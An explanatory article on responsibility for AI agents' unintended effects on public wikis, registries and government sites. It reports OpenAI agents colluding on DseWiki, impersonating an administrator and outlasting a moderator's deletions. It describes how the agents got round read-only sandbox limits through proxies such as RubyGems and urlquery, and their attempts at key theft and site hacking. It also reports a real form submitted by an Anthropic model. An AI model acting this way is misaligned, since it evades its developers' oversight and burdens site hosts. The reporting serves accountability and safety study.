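# Responsibility for AI agents' unintended effects on public wikis and other shared online services

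## The parties, the shared resources and what an external effect is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic train, test, and sell access to such models. In 2026 it emerged that agents in the companies' own training and testing runs had acted on other people's websites. They edited public wikis, submitted real government forms, and sent an open data service so many queries that they may have helped take part of it offline. As far as anyone has shown, no employee ordered these acts, and the sites' owners never agreed to them.

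### How an agent acts on a website

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that finds commands in the text, runs them, and returns the results to the model, which writes its next command. This loop can run for hours. When the model writes a command to open a web page, the software sends a request to the site's server, which returns the page. The site's owner often can't tell from the request alone whether it came from an agent or a person.

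The commands have to run on some computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model wants to take. They restrict what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world, and for some tasks OpenAI switches internet access off. (Wikis use the same word for something unrelated, a practice page where newcomers try out editing.)

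Most requests only fetch something. A write action is any request that changes something on the site's system, such as saving an edit, submitting a form or uploading a file. The technical standard for the web distinguishes requests that fetch from requests that submit. Blocking the second kind would not reliably stop an agent from making changes, because the site's programmer decides what each request does, and some servers save a change when they receive what looks like an ordinary request to open a page. Write actions therefore have to be identified by whether they change anything on the system, apart from adding the routine line to the access log.

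An agent can also write by accident. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Another Anthropic model was given a practice copy of a government form, but after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake, the model filled in and sent the real one.

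### Why the agents were on the live internet

Developers train agents largely by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, explains in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that the team gives the model its tools, and then they "lock it in a room, and it experiments". OpenAI can do this on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. His colleague Edward Sun adds that training works for any task whose outcome the team can grade. But that grade doesn't reflect effects on other people's websites unless someone includes them in the grading.

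Developers connected the training environment to the real web partly because their products browse real sites for customers, so practice on real sites is the obvious preparation. Research tasks also require facts stored on other people's servers. According to an OpenAI blog post quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, some of the affected sites belonged to governments and universities partly because tasks of this kind often direct models toward authoritative sources of public information.

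Cutting the connection is also difficult. An OpenAI security engineer says in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* that training runs need access to many outside resources, while thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says that a complete separation would practically require research teams to move into the data centres, a heavy burden for a company that did it alone.

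These drawbacks are real, but they no longer look decisive. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training and had built them "a cached version of the web", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company now considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had restricted live access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Nobody outside the companies yet knows how well agents learn from a stored copy. Still, it is hard to argue that frontier training needed the live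 web when OpenAI, the largest developer of frontier models, has resumed training without it.

### One task, five parties

Following a single task is the easiest way to see who is involved. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, reconstructed one in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

OpenAI is the developer, meaning the company that trains the model. An agent there received a timed series of look-up questions, usually five. One asked about tobacco use in the United States in 1990. In one example, the agent had almost sixteen minutes to give its first answer, then about 45 minutes of waiting, during which it could search the internet, and then about a minute to answer a follow-up question it had not seen before.

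The operator is whoever runs an agent and sets its task. In this case, the evidence again points to OpenAI, so the developer and operator were the same company.

The researchers could not establish whether the task belonged to training or to a test. If it was a test, there was also an evaluator, the person or team that designs or runs it. Evaluators may work for the developer, for a contractor, or for a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An outside evaluator that runs the agent on its own machines is also the operator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that a set of incidents the company had reported took place in other organisations' environments, and that the company has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices.

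OpenAI sent the task to sandboxes on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agents there could fetch pages from the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They found a way to write by fetching pages, and a swarm of them used it to leave notes for each other on DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers.

The host is the person or body that owns or maintains the site. DseWiki has at least two hosts. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer living in Austria who spoke to Reuters, provides hosting space and software for it and for five other affected wikis. Someone else runs the wiki itself and spent hours cleaning up. The host's users are the people who read the site and write on it. DseWiki has few users left (it had about twenty edits in a decade), but on a busier site users are the ones who find altered pages or a server that doesn't respond.

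The host and its users had no part in the run and no way of knowing about it. Press coverage uses the word "authorised" loosely. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents on the wikis were authorised to access the web, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. That permission came from the developer, OpenAI, but only a host can authorise what agents do on its server.

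### External effects

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who isn't involved in the activity that causes it, and that the price of the activity doesn't include. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the washing at the laundry next door. The factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage to the washing.

An external effect is a change or cost that an agent's run imposes on a host who is not a party to the run. The economics of external effects applies to agents with little adjustment. Suppose a run is worth *b* to the developer, costs the developer *c* in computing and salaries, and costs outsiders *e*. The developer has reason to launch it whenever *b* > *c*, but the run is worthwhile for everyone taken together only if *b* > *c* + *e*. A run with *c* < *b* < *c* + *e* therefore goes ahead and leaves the world worse off, even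 though nobody meant harm. If *e* is spread over a hundred hosts, as an hour of cleanup for one and a slow server for another, no single host has much reason to pursue the matter.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties to such a conflict could often settle it by bargaining, whichever side the law favoured, provided that bargaining cost little. The factory could pay the laundry, or the laundry could pay the factory to fit a filter. This condition fails badly for agents on a wiki, because the host doesn't know which company to bargain with and the company doesn't know that it has imposed a cost on that host. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has security staff, but it still remarked on how much effort it took to investigate its sites for activity by OpenAI's agents.

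An external effect need not be harmful. For example, an agent causes one when it corrects a misspelt place name on Wikipedia. An agent can also cause an external effect without misbehaving, as when its task requires it to download more pages than a small server can deliver. OpenAI uses "misaligned" for behaviour that its developers neither asked for nor approved, and "agent spam" for posts on other people's sites that may have to be cleaned up. The usual example of agent spam is wikis turned into message boards, which is also an external effect.

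### Misuse, hijacking and damage at home

Three other things produce similar headlines. One is misuse, where someone wants the bad result and uses a model to get it. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts of Chinese origin that generated divisive posts about American politics. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers’ Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale* reports on AkiraBot, a tool that search-engine spammers used to get past websites' filters. A host who finds two hundred junk messages may not be able to tell whether they came from AkiraBot or a research agent. But unlike the posts on DseWiki, which nobody chose to make, AkiraBot's messages came from people who chose to spam.

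An attacker can also hijack somebody else's agent by planting text where the agent will read it, which security researchers call prompt injection. A web page might carry a hidden instruction for any AI opening it to forward its user's emails. The model receives the page and its user's instructions as text in the same conversation, and it may follow the wrong ones. The author of the planted text is then the first person to blame. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's list of what its own agents did includes the similarly named "query or command injection", in which the agent instead enters instructions into someone else's website. The wiki agents are a borderline case of prompt injection. They picked up tricks for getting around their restrictions by reading one another's posts, so text from a web page did influence them, but other agents had written it and there was no outside attacker.

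Some damage falls on the agent's own user or developer. An agent that deletes its user's files harms, sometimes seriously, a person who chose to run it and who has a contract with the company that supplies it. Developers can be harmed too. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, OpenAI's agents overloaded the company's own package server, the machine from which programs fetch the software they need, and OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. No law had to make OpenAI do this, because it bore the harm and could see it. An external effect is different because the operator neither bears the harm nor can see it.

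### Public sites, and why a volunteer wiki is the hardest case

When used for what agents have been affecting, the term "public infrastructure" covers online services open to everyone, whoever owns them. These include wikis, open data services, government information sites and the registries from which programmers download code. The term covers DseWiki, which belongs to private individuals, and a police department's online tip form, which belongs to a city. It excludes a tax office's internal database, which is public in the sense that the state owns it but is open to almost nobody.

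The Wikimedia Foundation calls the open web "a public good", but economists would agree only in part. An encyclopedia article isn't used up when one more person reads it, but server capacity and the free time of the people who undo bad edits can run out.

Who owns a service still affects what happens after an incident. When Anthropic found that its models had acted on sites of federal, state and local agencies, it briefed the White House and informed each agency, according to Search Engine Journal. The Philadelphia police, who had received an invented tip about a homicide from Claude Haiku 4.5, published their own report and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The comparison is rough, since it involves two companies, and OpenAI later said that it had notified dozens of third parties. But unlike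 Leitner, a police department has a press office and a city government behind it.

A volunteer-run wiki combines these difficulties. Anyone may edit it, so an agent that saves an edit has not necessarily bypassed any access control. Wikipedia has a written rule that bots may edit once their owners have disclosed them and the community has approved them, so the Wikimedia Foundation could point out that nobody sought approval for the OpenAI agents. A small wiki may have no written rule about bots. Nobody is paid to monitor recent changes, so a flood of edits can continue until a volunteer notices it.

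The parties also have no negotiated contract to consult. A visitor can edit an open wiki without signing the kind of terms a company signs when it buys data from a supplier, which cover volume, purpose and what happens when something breaks. This is true even of the largest host, the Wikimedia Foundation. It has arrangements with several technology companies for streamlined access to its data, but not with OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*.

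### Developers' runs and customers' agents

External effects arise in two settings: a developer's own training and test runs, and the work of agents that customers operate after release. The two can look identical to the host. The researchers behind collusion.wiki had to combine several individually weak clues to argue that the agents on DseWiki belonged to an internal run. The volume of traffic implied automated control over many cloud machines at a cost few outsiders would pay, the questions matched no published test, and visitors from OpenAI's office addresses appeared on the wiki shortly before the agents stopped. OpenAI then confirmed the essential part, acknowledging on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, as The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports.

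Safeguards can differ between evaluations and customer use. Anthropic states that the models in the cyber evaluations behind its July disclosure ran without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) that it normally adds at general release to prevent misuse. The collusion.wiki researchers think that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the attack techniques that the wiki agents tried. Customers' agents may also work under tighter network rules. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code running in ChatGPT's sandbox could not make general requests to the internet, though it could install software through OpenAI's relays and a separate tool could fetch selected public addresses.

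A developer training an agent loses far less than a customer does by giving up write actions on live sites. A customer who asks an agent to book a table wants something to change on the restaurant's server, and the restaurant usually wants that too. A training run gains nothing from a real booking, since a realistic copy of the booking page would teach the agent much the same skill.

The two settings also divide knowledge and control differently. In an internal run, the developer chooses the task, runs the agent, and can keep the full transcript, including the model's working notes. After release, the customer chooses the task and the developer supplies the model and its safeguards, so possibly neither knows everything that happened. OpenAI's move to stored web pages applies only to its training environment, and ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* makes clear that users can still browse the web.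 If the move keeps training runs off the live web, the agents that hosts encounter from now on will increasingly be ones that customers sent.

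## The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is about 25 years old and was nearly dormant until agents from one of OpenAI's own runs edited it about 17,000 times between 24 May and 2 July 2026. The public learned of this on 4 September from the report on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents did far less damage here than in their July intrusion at Hugging Face, but outsiders can check this case because old versions of the wiki's pages are public.

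### How four outsiders found it

After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers searched the open internet for traces of AI agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that they asked Kimi K3, another company's AI model, which kinds of software an agent might be able to write to, and that its list included early wikis. They came across the DseWiki edits in late August.

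By then the wiki's moderator had deleted many of the pages. The researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, removed personal information, and put a copy online with the data. They also had a record of who had read the pages, which outsiders rarely get, because the wiki publishes its visitors' internet addresses.

The researchers did not have the agents' chain of thought (the working notes that a model writes before it acts), which OpenAI holds. The wiki shows that one agent asked for an answer and another supplied it, but not whether either had considered that OpenAI might forbid this. The researchers say that the notes would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives.

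### Why the agents shared answers

An agent had an advantage in the timed task if it learned the follow-up question early. It didn't necessarily know which part of the first question would change. If it could find out, it could use the long wait between the two questions to look up the right figure.

An agent could often learn from the others, because OpenAI gave many agents questions that others had already answered. So the agents posted the questions they had received, the answers they had found, and guesses about what was coming. Some also used the wiki for storage. One set of four pages held compressed pieces of a large American dataset on colleges and universities.

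OpenAI's read-only restriction did not stop the agents from writing. Von Arx thinks it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted the agents to coordinate or to post on the open web. Her group calls the agents' behavior collusion, which it defines as cooperating to gain an advantage on the task in a way the developer did not intend. This definition applies whether or not the agents knew they were cheating.

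It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught them to go there. If agents that used the wiki scored well, training would have strengthened the habit, and later agents would have started out knowing where to look. He presents this as a guess and asks OpenAI to confirm it. The explanation only works if the task was part of training rather than a test, which is uncertain. If Willison is right, OpenAI's grading rewarded agents for using someone else's website.

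### From the first links to the last edits

The earliest trace of the agents is from 11 May, when they tried to edit a different site, publictestwiki.com. Willison's timeline also lists "test link" edits they made that day on the practice page of another wiki. On 24 May they saved their first edit on DseWiki. For about three weeks they mostly posted lists of links to sources useful for their tasks.

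On 2 June, a moderator noticed and cleaned up what must have looked like ordinary spam, nineteen days before the first known visit from an OpenAI address.

On 16 June the agents began writing to each other directly, and the number of edits rose sharply. Over the next seven days they made around 13,000 edits, an average of one every 47 seconds, day and night. The moderator kept deleting posts, but the agents wrote new ones faster than one person could remove them, according to the German news agency dpa's report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*.

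On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer, and told the other agents where to find it. Agents also posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with a nearly identical name. On 20 June one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and fourteen minutes later another claimed that it had worked.

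Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk read some of the messages and compared them to the workings of an "underground network". The backup page alone doesn't justify that comparison. An agent that needs a page for its next answer has a reason to put it where it will survive, whether or not it understands that a person wants the page gone. The imitation of an administrator and the messages about how to avoid detection are harder to explain innocently, but the agents' chain of thought, which is missing, would help a good deal in interpreting them.

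Visitors from OpenAI-related addresses first appeared on 21 June. On 22 June the agents, which had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, abruptly stopped. The visitors were most active on 26 June, when 33 of their addresses loaded pages on the wiki. That day accounts for 30% of the page views that the researchers attribute to OpenAI's staff.

Agents returned on 1 and 2 July for a last burst of edits on a different topic. The researchers believe OpenAI probably intervened on 22 June, though a run that happened to finish that day would have left the same gap. If OpenAI did intervene, the July edits suggest it stopped one run without blocking others from the wiki.

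### What each of the counts measures

News reports of the case give several totals, most of which are compatible because they cover different things. The largest, about 18,000, is the number of posts the researchers had found by 4 September across all the sites they examined. About 17,000 of those were edits on DseWiki. The dpa report slightly overstates the DseWiki count by placing all 18,000 there.

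Seetharaman and Satter broke the story in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They give "more than 15,000" edits for DseWiki alone, a lower bound consistent with the researchers' figure of 17,000. That total includes the 13,000 edits made in the week from 16 June, so roughly three quarters of the activity took place in those seven days. A letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI refers to "nearly 20,000 covert messages", which loosely rounds up the largest figure.

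None of these figures is a count of agents. The researchers found over 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves, an average of between four and five edits per name. Some edits stored data rather than messages. The counts are also slightly low, because DseWiki's history only keeps edits longer than 64 characters and a few deleted pages can't be recovered.

Reading produced far more traffic than writing. In June alone, the researchers saw 380,901 requests, about nine a minute, from the tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages. They don't claim that all of them came from the agents that were posting. Even so, judging the load on the wiki's server by the number of edits would greatly underestimate it.

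The 18,000 was also an early figure for the wider activity. Within days, investigators were searching other sites for the same odd names and phrases. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23 more sites by 9 September, while Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), most of one volunteer group's finds were only a handful of posts each, and much of the group's evidence lacked independent confirmation. DseWiki remains the site where the agents' activity is best documented.

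### How the edits were traced to OpenAI

The names were the most obvious clue, but also the weakest. About half of them pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can type such a name into an open wiki, and agents on this one had already used an administrator's. The dates in the names are also unreliable, because OpenAI had apparently told each agent that it was running on a different, randomly chosen date. "Mar26" therefore doesn't show that an agent ran in March.

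The IP addresses behind the edits are somewhat better evidence. Of the 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI runs many of its models. Azure rents machines to anyone who pays, so the addresses can't identify the customer. But they make a prankster using a personal laptop unlikely, and they fit OpenAI better than its main competitors, which rely less on Azure.

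Requests to read the pages provide a stronger link between the agents that wrote the pages and OpenAI's models. Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received requests from OpenAI's page-fetching tool. OpenAI publishes the addresses that this tool uses, and an outsider would struggle to fake them.

The evidence doesn't establish who was running OpenAI's models. Collusion.wiki acknowledges that an outside customer could have rented Azure machines and run the models on them. It argues against this largely on the basis of cost, which assumes that no customer had both the money and a reason to spend it. Its argument against the operator being a customer of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, is stronger, because an operation of this size would have needed to start Codex's cloud machines automatically, and customers have no way to do that.

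The visits from OpenAI bear on when the company knew. Thirteen of the visiting internet addresses belong to blocks that public registries list under OpenAI, and the browsing from them looked human. This is solid evidence that somebody at OpenAI was reading the wiki. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees because the browsing was very similar, but that attribution depends on their judgement. At least 20 of the 33 addresses seen on 26 June must come from this less certain group.

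The timeline's wording also became firmer, from "OpenAI-related" addresses in the version published on 4 September to employees' addresses in a later one. Neither version shows what the visitors did after reading. The claim that they stopped the agents rests on the timing, since the first visit was on 21 June and the agents were silent from 22 June.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. According to dpa, it did not confirm the researchers' other findings, such as the false administrator account. The evidence for the dates and contents of the posts therefore still comes from the wiki's own records, which anyone can inspect.

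### What OpenAI knew, and when

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter, for their article of 4 September, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki activity "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits to the wiki suggest that some staff knew by 21 June, almost eleven weeks before publication. Both accounts can be true if the news took time to reach senior people. OpenAI has not given a date.

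Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison rightly calls this denial quite narrow. It covers only the legal team and one incident, while the sources said that lawyers and others had resisted a wider investigation. The denial and most of the sources' account could therefore both be true.

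Willison is also puzzled that anyone would try to hide the episode when the evidence was on public websites, which is a fair point against a deliberate cover-up. OpenAI may simply have put the wiki aside while it dealt with a much larger crisis, and not seen a duty to tell anyone. Either way, the hosts heard nothing from the company.

On the day of publication, OpenAI would not tell TechCrunch whether the agents were its own or when it had learned of them (*Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet*, 2026). Its spokesperson complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show the company the report beforehand. A day later, OpenAI posted its acknowledgement on X. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

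### Misalignment or a security incident

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode earlier because it considered it a case of misalignment, like others it had already described. It had treated the Hugging Face episode as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and third parties, and said it had investigated immediately and disclosed the matter the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Reuters's *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known and why it had waited.

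The distinction is a reasonable way to decide how urgently engineers should respond, since a break-in can expose passwords and customer data, and nobody has shown that this happened on DseWiki. But it is a poor way to decide whom to tell. "Misalignment" means that a model acted against its developer's wishes, so a company can classify an episode that way without considering the person who runs the website, who in this case was deleting pages by hand.

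There is also disagreement about whether the wiki episode was entirely harmless. The researchers found that agents had tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. A later Reuters article described the agents' use of these sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. A failed attempt may leave the host with nothing to repair, but if Olejnik is right, OpenAI's case for leaving the episode out of its security reporting looks weaker.

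### Who was told

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack couldn't have covered the wiki. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit whose chief scientist took part with two staff members of the evaluation group METR. The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August don't explicitly mention the wiki. OpenAI says it would not have belonged there because the two episodes were unrelated, and the collusion.wiki researchers also think two separate groups of agents were probably involved. That is a good reason to leave the wiki out of a report on Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

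In a letter of 10 August, members of Congress including Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or evaluation. Casar's office says that OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them. The dates fit the events on the wiki, but they also fit the first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary, on 26 May, in the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face incident. The footnote did not mention that a volunteer in the German-speaking world had been cleaning up after OpenAI's agents.

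The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that European regulators had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when it had arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Without that date, we cannot know whether OpenAI told the regulator during the summer or only once the press had the story. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately.

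Leitner, who hosts the wiki, had still not heard from OpenAI by 9 September, and he declined to say whether he had spoken to the authorities. He didn't blame the agents, which he thought had only done what they were created to do. He said responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind" the machine. Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator for comment.

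## Wikimedia, RubyGems and government sites: the wider record

Nobody has reported another outside site where agents wrote to each other on anything like the scale of the DseWiki message board, but the behavior that led to it is common. Repeatedly in 2026, an agent with a routine factual question to answer couldn't open the page it wanted and tried to make someone else's server open it instead. Agents tried to use a citation tool, a shared notepad, a documentation site and a security scanner as proxies, which are servers that fetch pages on another computer's behalf.

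Many of these incidents therefore have two hosts: one whose data the agent wanted, and one whose machine it used to get there.

### Wikimedia

After the first reports about OpenAI's agents, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites, concentrating on agents operated by OpenAI. Its findings, published on 5 October 2026, include edits that the Foundation believes came from such agents. Almost all were tests on the wikis' practice pages, and none appeared on a page that general readers see. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that the edits "were not published". This is easy to misread, because the agents did save the edits, though in places where few people look.

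A few edits, which are more worrying, changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation believes they were "potentially malicious" and intended to turn the tool into a proxy. A citation tool contacts other websites to look up sources, so it is a plausible target for an agent that can't contact those websites itself.

Agents that the Foundation believes were OpenAI's also tried and failed to break into its public Etherpad, a note-taking tool, and to fetch data from other websites through it. Other agents, also "likely" OpenAI's, used Etherpad to take notes on their tasks. The Foundation found no evidence that agents coordinated on its systems, as they had on DseWiki, or that they compromised any system or data.

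Reading was by far the largest activity. The agents made millions of automated requests to the interfaces that programs use to retrieve Wikimedia's content. They crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of media files. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone run complex searches of the database. The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. Its caution is reasonable because many other bots also put load on Wikimedia's servers, and the Foundation hasn't isolated the agents' share.

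The further wikis that outside searchers had listed by September, many with only a few posts, look more like Wikimedia than like DseWiki.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a registry where programmers publish and download Ruby code packages. According to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), agents uploaded a first package there on 5 May and over 2,000 more on 11 and 12 May. The registry's staff, who described the traffic as an attack meant to overwhelm the service, stopped new sign-ups for four days. By 13 May they had removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents uploaded five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

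The agents used the packages to reach the web. When someone publishes a package on RubyGems, a separate service called RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation for it. The agents put code in their packages that ran on RubyDoc's servers during this step and fetched pages from British local councils. One agent left a comment in its code naming documents from Southwark, a London borough, as the target. The agents then uploaded what they had collected to RubyGems in new packages, as TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes.

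All of this information was public, and TechRadar wonders why the agents didn't just download it. They probably couldn't. OpenAI has since said that its agents used RubyGems "to access the internet", which suggests they had no ordinary way to open the councils' pages. But Kitts and her colleagues had only the packages as evidence and say they don't know why the agents chose this route.

On 12 May the agents also tried to exploit a flaw, unknown at the time, to steal other users' API keys, the secret codes that let a program act for an account. Anyone with a stolen key could have uploaded packages in its owner's name. RubyGems confirmed to the researchers that the method could have worked under narrow conditions, for example if a user with the right software version logged in within an hour of the attack. Its staff independently found and fixed the flaw in July. Their reviews found no evidence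 that anyone had exploited it, though the researchers can't entirely rule that out.

The three researchers identified OpenAI, though TechRadar mistakenly credits the report to RubyGems itself. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, which is as weak a clue here as it was on DseWiki. A detection program classed the packages it was given as machine-written, but that doesn't point to any particular company. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. The RubyGems agents looked for the same kind of files using the same retrieval tricks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two groups had 49 files in common.

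OpenAI then confirmed the main point, that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This describes the tasks fairly but leaves out the attempt to steal keys, which hosts would not consider benign.

### Government sites

The most serious government case was in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The Australian authorities said the agent had reached no individual's personal data and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments. Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said agents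 had tried four government sites and got into one, where they wrote files to an internal server.

Outsiders found traces of a related attempt. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, examined the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address in its own browser and shows what happens. Agents had been using it as a proxy. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe three occasions on which agents failed to get data by normal means and then tried to hack the site that held it:

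- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May
- Data USA, a public data service, on 28 May
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, on 20 and 21 June

Each time the agents made only a few attempts, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded. The researchers link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents from DseWiki because of shared targets, tactics and timing, but they don't link the New Mexico attempts to those agents. None of the three tasks was related to computer security.

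The same records show activity dating back to at least 6 March, about two months before RubyGems. On that day an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics by requesting them directly, then through a service that converts web pages to text, and finally by packing a small program into a web address. Cable and colleagues also found cruder attempts from November 2025, some aimed at historical theme park data, but are less sure that the same agents were involved. They think the agents may have learned these methods over one or more training runs. The growing sophistication fits that explanation, but it would also fit a series of newer, more capable models.

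The American cases that OpenAI has confirmed are milder. Its agents accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI says it found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC data, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays reporting by the BBC, adds that agents used tools meant for software developers to access the Census data and reposted SEC data on another site. Gândul's headline claims that the agents broke into US government sites, well beyond what OpenAI confirmed.

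Transluce also found a rudimentary attempt, apparently by agents from OpenAI, to hack a site of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department reported no effect on its website or databases. Transluce found other activity at the Justice and Commerce departments and on state sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it told Huamani and Burke (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026) that some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

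### The United Nations statistics site

In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, independent researcher Rowan H-J (2026) used Transluce's data to examine one target, the statistics site of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. H-J counted about 16,500 scans of the site through urlquery between 13 April and 19 June. That averages one scan every six minutes, which is persistent rather than overwhelming. The agents seem to have wanted ordinary trade and development statistics.

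The site provided some of its data only in response to requests sent the way a browser submits data, and OpenAI's agents apparently could only fetch data. So they had urlquery's browser submit the requests for them, and later found a way around the site's rule. They also guessed at the names of data fields and disguised parts of their requests to get past a filter that, according to Rowan H-J, didn't exist. Infobae reported that the site had installed a filter specifically to block the agents and that they defeated it, which makes the episode sound more like a break-in than the underlying report does.

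Rowan H-J calls it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's, and the case is strong. On 6 June, forty minutes after a scan, an agent created a page on FractalWiki, another wiki that OpenAI's agents used, listing the exact addresses the scans had requested. Of the 54 Azure IP addresses behind that page and other UN-related activity on the wiki, 45 had also edited DseWiki. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the agents were its own. It says it is reviewing the findings and has offered the UN a briefing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*.

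Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, told reporters that the agents' activity bordered on hacking but was mainly extremely aggressive data collection. The agents used an access key, but the UN site sends that key to every visitor's browser.

### Hugging Face

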